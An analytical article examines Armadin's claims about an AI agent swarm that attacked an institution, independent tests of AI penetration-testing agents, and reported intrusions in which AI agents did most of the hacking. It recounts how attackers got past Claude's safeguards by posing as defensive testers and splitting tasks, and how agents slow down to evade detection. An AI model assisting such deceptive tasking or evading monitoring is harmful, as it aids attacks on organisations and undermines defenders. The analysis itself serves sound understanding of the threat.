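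The 17 million actions are less impressive than they sound. Armadin doesn't define an action, and if each request sent to a server counts as one, an ordinary scanner could reach the same total by running 680 checks on each of 25,000 services. Armadin says the models processed tens of billions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), or about 600 to 6,000 per action. An agent that reviews its notes before every decision often needs thousands of tokens each time, so many of the actions were probably requests that an agent sent in batches with a single command.

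The swarm averaged 450,000 actions per path, but most of them presumably went on checks that found nothing, so the average doesn't show how many actions a path needs. For a customer, the wasted actions matter only if they cost money or strain the network. They do, however, make the attack easy to detect. The swarm worked at about 66 actions a second for three days and set off alarms throughout, whereas many real intruders do as little as possible to avoid being noticed. The test is therefore better evidence of how thoroughly Armadin searches than of whether TENEX.ai would catch a patient intruder.

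The 38 paths are the most important result, but that number also depends on how one counts. Suppose an attacker has three ways into a network, four ways to move from there to the main servers, and three valuable systems to reach from those. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths, built from only ten steps. Armadin doesn't reveal how much its paths overlapped or where they ended. They might be 38 separate routes to the institution's most sensitive data, or variations on a few routes to something less valuable. If the paths overlapped heavily, the institution could close many of them by fixing one shared step.

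Armadin gives only a vague idea of what the weaknesses were. It says the swarm mapped the institution's "dependency graph", which shows the software each program relies on as it runs. Most organisations work from a software bill of materials, a written list of a program's components that can differ from what is in use. According to the release, the weaknesses looked like ordinary engineering practice. A scanner would struggle to find such problems, but the release gives no example, even in general terms.

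Armadin's claim that the swarm discovered and analysed "petabytes" of data about the institution's attack surface is also hard to take literally. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and collecting just one in three days would mean receiving about 31 gigabits a second continuously, several hundred times the speed of a typical home connection. The institution would surely have noticed that much traffic. More likely, Armadin gathered the data before the three days began, or counted large existing collections of internet records that the swarm searched for the institution's addresses.

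### What the defenders did

The account of TENEX.ai's work has more serious gaps. The release omits how many of the 38 paths the defenders stopped and how soon they noticed any of them. TENEX.ai must have some of this information, because for each of the 238 findings it recorded whether the institution's logs contained proof of what the attacker had done and which existing alarms had detected it. A count of the findings that no alarm detected would be among the most useful results of the exercise, but neither company has published one.

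TENEX.ai reports that it reconstructed 38 attack paths and reached a conclusion on 238 findings, exactly the numbers that Armadin found. The defenders seem more likely to have received Armadin's list at some point and searched the logs for evidence of each entry than to have discovered everything independently, since the question of whether a finding "could be proven" makes sense only to someone who already has the finding. Checking a list would still be useful work, but it is much easier than picking out an unknown intruder's path from 231 billion events.

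The release estimates that the same investigation would have taken human analysts 2,400 hours, "roughly four months for a five-person team". But 2,400 hours split among five people is twelve 40-hour weeks each, which is less than three months. It would take four months if each analyst spent only about 28 hours a week on the investigation, which is realistic allowing for meetings and holidays, but the release doesn't mention such an allowance. The estimate works out at about ten hours per finding, which is plausible for careful forensic work. However, nobody ran the investigation by hand, so the saving is a guess by the company that sells the AI alternative.

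No human team attacked the institution for comparison either, so we don't know how many of the 38 paths five good testers would have found in three days, or whether they would have found others that the swarm missed. Armadin doesn't say how much the attack cost. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 10 to 90 billion tokens would cost $10,000 to $90,000. At $10 per million, the cost would be $100,000 to $900,000. That range is too wide to show whether the swarm was cheaper than the people it might replace, and it excludes the cost of the staff who supervised the swarm.

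It is also unclear how often the swarm was wrong. Armadin calls its 38 paths validated, but doesn't report how many suspected paths failed when the agents tried them or how many of the 238 findings the institution later rejected. Some of the 101,169 alerts may also have had nothing to do with the attack. A legal notice at the end of the release describes it as marketing material and offers no guarantee of its "accuracy, completeness, or reliability". This means that Armadin doesn't stand behind the numbers as a researcher would stand behind a published result, though lawyers add such notices as a precaution and this one doesn't mean that the numbers are false.

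Armadin, the attacker, and TENEX.ai, the defender, both benefit from a story in which a huge attack meets an equally impressive defence. Both also joined an industry group for AI-run security operations that ExtraHop (2026), a network security company, launched less than two weeks before the release. Andreessen Horowitz, which led TENEX.ai's seed round in 2025, co-led Armadin's Series B about two months after the companies described the test. These ties are not evidence of wrongdoing. Andreessen Horowitz may have been able to ask TENEX.ai privately how well the swarm had performed, in which case the investors may have had better evidence than the public.

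The institution could settle many of these points, but it remains anonymous. As of early December 2026, no customer appears to have published its own account of an Armadin attack, and Armadin does not seem to have published a technical paper since the release. Prospective customers would learn more from even a short statement by the institution, listing how many of the 38 paths were new to its staff and how many it has since closed, than from the count of 17 million actions.

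## How do AI attackers perform in independent tests?

No outside researcher appears to have published a test of Armadin's own agents, but several groups have tested other AI attackers and reported both successes and failures. The results depend heavily on which skill is tested: finding a flaw in a program's code, turning that flaw into a working exploit, or moving through a whole network. Moving through a network often depends less on clever code than on forgotten passwords and careless settings. Armadin mainly sells this last skill, so the network tests are the most relevant to its claims.

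### Ten professionals and an AI on a university network

The closest comparison with human testers took place on a large research university's computer science networks, which connect about 8,000 machines. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for ways in, starting with an ordinary student's account. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns jobs to other agents (up to eight at once in this test), and a separate stage tries to remove false and duplicate findings before they are submitted. The researchers ran one version using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and another using a mixture of models from several companies, and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

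| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 (100%) | 1st |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 (55%) | 7th |
| All ten professionals together | 71 | 69 (97%) | – |

ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring, which gave points for technical difficulty as well as severity. On a plain count of valid findings, it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each. False alarms are a clearer weakness. The ten professionals made two between them, while the better version of ARTEMIS made two and the GPT-5 version made five. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a factory password when the server had sent it back to the login page.

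The study's best-known figure, $18 an hour, is the cost of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, while a professional costs about $60. Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding and the second-placed version about $66. These figures exclude the wages of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

The agents also missed flaws that most of the professionals found. Eight of the ten professionals realised they could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS, which worked through typed commands, reported some minor settings on the tool and moved on. Working through typed commands helped it with an old server. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into the server, but none of the humans did, because their modern browsers refused to open its login page.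 When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all of them, which suggests that it had the technical skill but did not recognise where to use it.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This is encouraging for Armadin, whose engineers build such software. But the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones have done much harder tasks with less help.

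### Simulated company networks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built for attack practice. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, became the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

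AISI also measures progress with shorter, self-contained tasks, which it rates by how long a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes if given a fixed budget. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks rated at more than eight hours on every attempt. These were the longest tasks AISI had, so it could no longer measure the model's limit.

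The newest results come from a harder range called Zero Energy, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route to the goal built in by its designers. AISI built it with SpecterOps, the maker of BloodHound, to resemble a well-protected company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems.

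GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

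The median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, the tens of billions of tokens in Armadin's three-day test would have cost between $23,000 and $207,000, though Armadin may pay a different price and use different models.

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended because a badly configured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, the test measured what an intruder can do after getting past the outer defences, so it provides little evidence about the complete attacks from outside that Armadin advertises. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The models ran without the safeguards that restrict hacking in their public versions.

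Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. They are larger and usually depend on cloud services, which the range did not include, but they also contain old and forgotten systems that a newly built range lacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. ARTEMIS's results a year earlier would hardly have justified even that cautious statement.

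### From a known flaw to a working exploit

The most detailed study of exploits, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. V8 is a hard target because it ships on billions of devices and its makers have surrounded it with protections. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who turns one of its known flaws into a full exploit. Lee and Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, a company that organises rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

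Earlier tests often counted a crash as a success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Lee and Brumley therefore divided exploitation into stages and had software check each one. They gave the models the patch for each flaw, which shows where the faulty code is. The table shows on how many flaws each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
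|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained limited control inside V8 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past V8's own containment | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran any code it chose | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The models available to the public in May could mostly show that a flaw existed but could do little to exploit it. Mythos Preview, by contrast, went on to a full exploit in 18 of the 21 cases where it got past V8's containment. Each run cost an average of $204, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 per fully exploited flaw. That is far below Google's reward, although a complete attack on an ordinary user would also have to escape the browser's outer protection.

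Better software around the model mattered less here than it had for ARTEMIS. Running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's command-line tool raised the number of full exploits from zero to one, while switching to Mythos Preview raised the number to 18. If the same holds for attacks on networks, much of the improvement in a product like Armadin's will come from new models, which its competitors may also be able to use.

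*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked whether the spring jump was real. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributes to comparisons that used either an early version of Mythos Preview or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

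Those results are already out of date. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of V8 flaws, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The test went from nearly impossible for public models to fully solved in about four months, so it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

A harder test gives the model no patch or known flaw to work from. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes one such test, FrontierCyber, which the AI security company Irregular built from real phones, databases, online services and networks with their defences in place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, carried out with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used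 database system and built an exploit that took control of the server program. Neither model solved a challenge in the top difficulty band, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The lower bands are only rough guides to difficulty, since both models solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges than of the "Medium" ones.

### Finding flaws in code

It is harder to show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 well-known organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average, and the rise began when the model appeared. But Anthropic was also giving its testers up to $100 million worth of free use. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them.

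Results from curl, a data-transfer program used in many other products, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. But curl is a hard test because it is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model helped mostly with sorting the findings. A model that can build an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real, so it raises fewer false alarms, and it is better at judging which flaws are serious.

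Even strong models miss most flaws in a single pass. *DeepsecBench*, from the web hosting company Vercel, tests models on a codebase with 231 known flaws, which is kept secret so that no model can have memorised the answers. In July 2026 the best run found 30.7% of the flaws, and 20 of the 25 runs found less than 20%. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports a similar pattern for a single type of flaw, which lets one user open another user's records. When the models flagged something, they were usually right, but GLM-5.3 and versions of Grok 4.6 found only 13% to 17% of the flaws. Semgrep sells its own code scanner, so it has some interest in showing the models' limits.

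### Why a second run finds something new

A language model chooses its next word partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge, and one may open a file that the other never reaches. If each run finds a flaw with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, at least one of *n* runs will find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flaw that one run finds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of being found in five runs and 97% in ten. This is the simplest argument for a swarm. A company can start a thousand agents as easily as ten if it can pay for them, but it would struggle to hire even a second team of human testers.

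Repeated runs find additional real flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), each model searched the same code twice, and the researchers confirmed the findings. A model's average run found only about 68% to 91% of the flaws it found in the two runs combined. Aikido, the Belgian security company, ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling the three runs substantially improved most models' coverage, according to PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers. Human testers also miss flaws that others find. The ten professionals at the university found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but none found more than 13.

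The formula is too optimistic because runs of the same model are not independent. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. If the runs had been independent, together they would have covered about 79 flaws, but they covered 63. A third attempt at the failures added one and further attempts added none, leaving 36 flaws that the agent could not reproduce.

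*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) shows the same limit in attacks on a running system. Four models attacked one target 100 times each, and their methods and results varied widely from run to run. A password found in one service also opened another, and the Qwen model discovered this in 57% of runs, so five runs would almost certainly include at least one success. The Claude and Gemini models never discovered it, though service faults cut short 39 of Claude's runs. Running more copies of a model helps if it sometimes succeeds, but a step it always fails may require a different model.

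Agents that share what they find may get further than agents working alone. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects and discussed their work on a shared forum. They found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents that each searched an assigned piece of code alone found 21. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both groups. The comparison favours the forum group, which used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the code that both groups searched, the cost per vulnerability was similar. The forum group's advantage was its freedom to choose its targets, build its own tools and specialise.

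Anthropic also found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices and therefore the same mistakes. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their work. A swarm of 26,000 agents, like the one in Armadin's test, may therefore produce far fewer than 26,000 different ideas. Mixing models, as the more successful version of ARTEMIS did, should help, but Armadin has not published how many models it uses.

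### Defenders, unfamiliar systems and checking

Almost none of these tests had defenders who responded to the attack. AISI's earlier ranges had neither active defenders nor defensive software, and a model AISI tested there faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but nobody monitored the alerts or removed the intruder. At the university, the IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The NCSC therefore warns that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations centre.

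The limited evidence on stealth is unimpressive. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tasks that require avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its other scores rose sharply. A customer that only wants a list of attack paths can ignore this, because it can tell its defenders to let the agents work, but stealth matters more to a customer that wants a red-team exercise.

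The tests also cover a narrow range of systems. The university's machines mostly ran Unix-type systems, and Zero Energy was a small Windows network with no cloud services. A bank or a hospital may run programs that exist nowhere else, so no model will have practised on them. In a real cloud system, however, a model tested by AISI found a five-step path that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only one case, but it closely matches the kind of path Armadin says it finds.

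Published costs usually leave out the people who check the results. Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still needed staff to direct the models and confirm their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Running more agents adds to that work. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), several models scanned the same code five times. Of the reported flaws that the security company Snyk's own scanner had also found, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other reports, only 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared in just one. An average run produced 71 of these other reports, so pooling five runs more than doubled the number that somebody had to check.

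Some of the extra reports will be real flaws, and others will only reflect inconsistent judgments by the model. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans produced 243 different findings, only 56 of which appeared in all ten. Every scan started from the same list of suspicious places in the code. Nearly all the differences arose because the model classified a place as faulty in one run and harmless in another, so a larger total did not necessarily mean more real vulnerabilities.

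A successful attack on a network can leave proof. Lee and Brumley accepted an exploit only if it returned a secret value that the model could not have guessed, and Irregular hides uniquely named files and apps in its targets. A customer of Armadin could do the same by placing a file with a random code among its most sensitive records. If an agent returned the code, that would show it could reach those records.

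## Are real attackers already using AI agents?

State-backed hackers and criminals have used AI agents in real break-ins since at least September 2025, and by November 2026 the FBI was warning companies about such attacks. In most reported cases, the agents did the bulk of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and decided what to steal. Armadin's business depends on this trend, because customers who expect to be attacked by swarms of AI agents will value a simulated attack more.

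### Mandia's forecast

Mandia expects almost all attacks to be automated within about two years and thinks attackers have the advantage for now. He explained his view in March 2026, less than three weeks after Armadin's launch, in a joint interview with Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two."

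Mandia argues that even before AI, one attacker could make work for millions of defenders, because a single new exploit could threaten everyone who runs the software. AI widens this gap by making flaws much easier to find but not to repair. He added that agents work on hundreds of things at once, and that Armadin's own can get past the security software on a company's computers in under an hour. Armadin doesn't seem to have published any test supporting that figure.

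In March, Stamos, who works for another security company, Corridor, thought AI had made flaws easy to find but could not yet turn them into exploits that beat modern protections. He expected it to be able to within perhaps six months to a year. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. He also expected that once China's open models matched the American ones of the time, any 19-year-old in St Petersburg would have the abilities of an elite researcher.

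Mandia's forecast combines two claims, that AI will do nearly all the work in an attack and that most criminals will use it this way. The first could be true of a few spectacular operations while most criminals carry on as before. Evidence for the first claim has accumulated quickly, but the second is much harder to check.

### The cases up to September 2026

The first well-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests, and it split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.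 Claude mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made nearly all the important decisions, choosing the targets and approving when to start exploiting a flaw, when to use stolen logins, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was therefore only about 3% to 6%.

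The group got into only a handful of the 30 organisations. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its claims. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake on the university network. Recorded Future (2026), which sells threat intelligence and so has little commercial reason to play down threats, concluded that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations".

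At a conference in March 2026, venture capitalists and defence technology executives said that attackers had fully automated their operations within the previous six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026). The panel included an executive from Booz Allen Hamilton, which had just launched a cyber defence product, and an investor from a fund that specialises in security. Their claim was at best premature, because Google's researchers, who see far more intrusions than most, said in September that they had still not observed a fully autonomous operation in the wild, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

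In one case from that spring, an AI agent apparently switched targets on its own after its first attack failed, but it still didn't break in. On 30 July Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent orders through a messaging app to an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In a session on 7 May, the agent tried to exploit a known flaw in one product, but the target's settings blocked it. The agent then dropped that product, compared the alternatives by how many copies were online and how serious their flaws were, and picked another. It found about 25,000 copies in China, sampled roughly 100, probed about 40 and identified three with the flaw. It couldn't get into any of the three because the exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the first one.

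The same hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still calls the agent's failure narrow and says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That time estimate is hard to believe, because even 200 hours would mean five hours for each of the 40 machines the agent probed, mostly to read a version number. The agent's change of plan is more impressive, since an ordinary script would have stopped at the first failure.

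Unit 42 could read all this only because the agent made a mistake. When told to set up a file server, it shared the hacker's entire home folder with the internet, including the logs of its own attacks. Investigators are more likely to see careless attackers in this much detail than careful ones, so the public record may understate what the best attackers can do.

By September there were also reports of successful attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, intruders broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) reports that AI agents did nearly all the work. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*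 (2026) reports that in most of the hacking cases Anthropic described, AI ran the operation directly while people set the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", since it picked the most notable ones. But none of the hackers used its strongest models, so the cases don't show the most that AI could do for an attacker.

The headline of Shao (2026), *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, matters for Armadin's market. A skilled team that needs two weeks for a break-in will choose victims who can cover two weeks of wages, but if agents can do it overnight for a few hundred dollars, a regional dentist's billing company becomes worth attacking. Armadin, however, sells to Fortune 500 companies, not to these smaller victims.

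### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing. It contains no AI model, so users connect their own. A planning agent breaks a goal into tasks and assigns them to worker agents. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains that the agents record what they learn in two graphs, one of the target's systems and one of the steps tried so far, and that the planner consults the second before choosing what to do next. Another agent writes up the results with proof, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Armadin describes its own product in broadly the same way. It may do each part far better, but the combination of a swarm of agents and a graph is already public.

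On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written jointly with Mandiant, described intrusions in which attackers had used ARTEX and similar programs. The fullest account of its findings is @IT's Japanese article *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026). The attackers got in by familiar means, using stolen logins and unpatched flaws. The agents then explored the network, checked what each account could do and changed their approach after errors. In one case, they triggered 27 events in 23 seconds. They could also be clumsy. Some appear to have overwritten each other's work, and in one intrusion a test email went to more than 1,300 employees. Some lacked the permissions they needed, and security software stopped others from spreading.

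CrowdStrike traced one campaign to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda, which began using ARTEX on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. A human operator still directed the campaign, in Mandarin, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. That would cost about $3,200 at the $2.30 per million tokens of AISI's median run, but the group probably paid less because it relied mainly on DeepSeek.

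The campaign's success rate depends on what counts as a breach. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations, less than 5% of those targeted. But The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives CrowdStrike's count of breached targets as about 140. Headlines tend to count getting a reply from a vulnerable machine as well as installing a back door on it, although the two are very different.

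In its 13 November alert, the FBI said that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and cited the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A separate attack, on customers of the backup service ConnectWise, gave attackers a route into the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations. CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China probably carried out the South Korean attacks, which supports the FBI's view that people with little expertise can now run complex operations. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that, less than two weeks after the alert, Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, known for spying on US telephone companies.

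On 16 November, Google gave its first example of an attack program with no human in the loop. Researchers had found an exposed server running a set of agents that compared web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server also held stolen data, but the agents may not have taken it, because the server contained other hacking tools too. A note in the settings described the system as a "pilot", but Google had seen nothing like it two months earlier.

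Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's October report, still saw no evidence of fully autonomous hacking in the ARTEX campaigns. Google expects sophisticated attacks of that kind within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. That window, February to May 2027, is well within Mandia's two years.

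The published times vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the attackers did | Time taken | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Went from searching for exposed passwords to taking data | 5 minutes | Help Net Security |
| Went from a first stolen account to deep access, fastest case | 15 minutes | @IT |
| The same, usual case | about 4 hours | @IT |
| Planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords | under 6 hours | Help Net Security |
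| Took data on about 200 organisations from a software provider | about 34 hours | The Tribune |

Investigators tend to publish the fastest cases, so the usual figure of four hours is the most informative. A security operations centre that answers alerts the next morning would be too late for nearly every case in the table.

### How common are these attacks?

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-run attacks or a reliable estimate of their share of all attacks. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on misuse, based on 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period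 to 56% in the second. But Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to study, and it can't see what hackers do with other companies' models. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models.

Other evidence points the same way, though it doesn't provide the missing number. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the incident response firms he called for help were fully booked. This is one person's account of one weekend, but we would expect such a shortage if attacks were rising faster than firms could hire.

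There is no good average for the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use either. According to ETV Bharat's *Google finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the program that Google found on the exposed server could attack within hours of a patch. Attackers also exploit flaws that have no patch yet. Google counted 22 such exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, but the figures don't show how many of the 22 were found with AI's help. AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online. Counting published exploits would therefore exaggerate the danger, although defenders still have to check them.

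Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Google advertises Mandiant's services on the same page as its October report, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike are Armadin's partners. Microsoft also sells security products, and Anthropic sells the models. Their interests don't make the cases false, and some of their findings make the threat look smaller. Palo Alto's Unit 42 published an agent's failure, and Google contradicted the claim that autonomous attacks had already arrived. The FBI doesn't sell security products, but its alert draws partly on the companies' findings. The bias is probably in which cases the companies publicise and how they describe possible future attacks.

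The evidence so far supports Mandia's view of how much of an attack AI can do. Agents have done most of the hands-on work in several successful break-ins, and human involvement has shrunk from approving each main step to none in one pilot. The evidence does not yet support his claim that almost all attacks will be like this by 2028, because there is no count of attacks on which to base such a forecast. His prediction could still come true, given that state-backed hackers were using ARTEX within a few months of its publication.

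### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Mandia's other claim, that attackers have the advantage for now, faces better objections. One is that most intruders don't get in through software flaws. John Hultquist of Google told the Czech magazine Computertrends that about 30% of incidents begin with an exploit. The rest begin in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceived employee, which even immediate patching would not prevent.

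This weakens the argument from cheap exploits more than it weakens Mandia's forecast, because agents can also use passwords. Microsoft described one attack in which a Chinese group using ARTEX made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. Hultquist also expects agents to get better at deception by tailoring their approach to each person they target. Still, the 30% figure is a good reason for a company to fix its login system before buying a faster way to find flaws.

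Thousands of failed logins a minute are also easy to notice. The UK's NCSC said in November that programs like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed", and Microsoft found that ARTEX uses no new techniques. Existing defences can therefore stop it if they are switched on and somebody responds in time, which is difficult when an intruder may need only 15 minutes. The NCSC expects quieter programs, and Mandia told Otto that Armadin's agents can already slow down to human speed to avoid setting off alarms. If so, others can presumably build agents that do the same.

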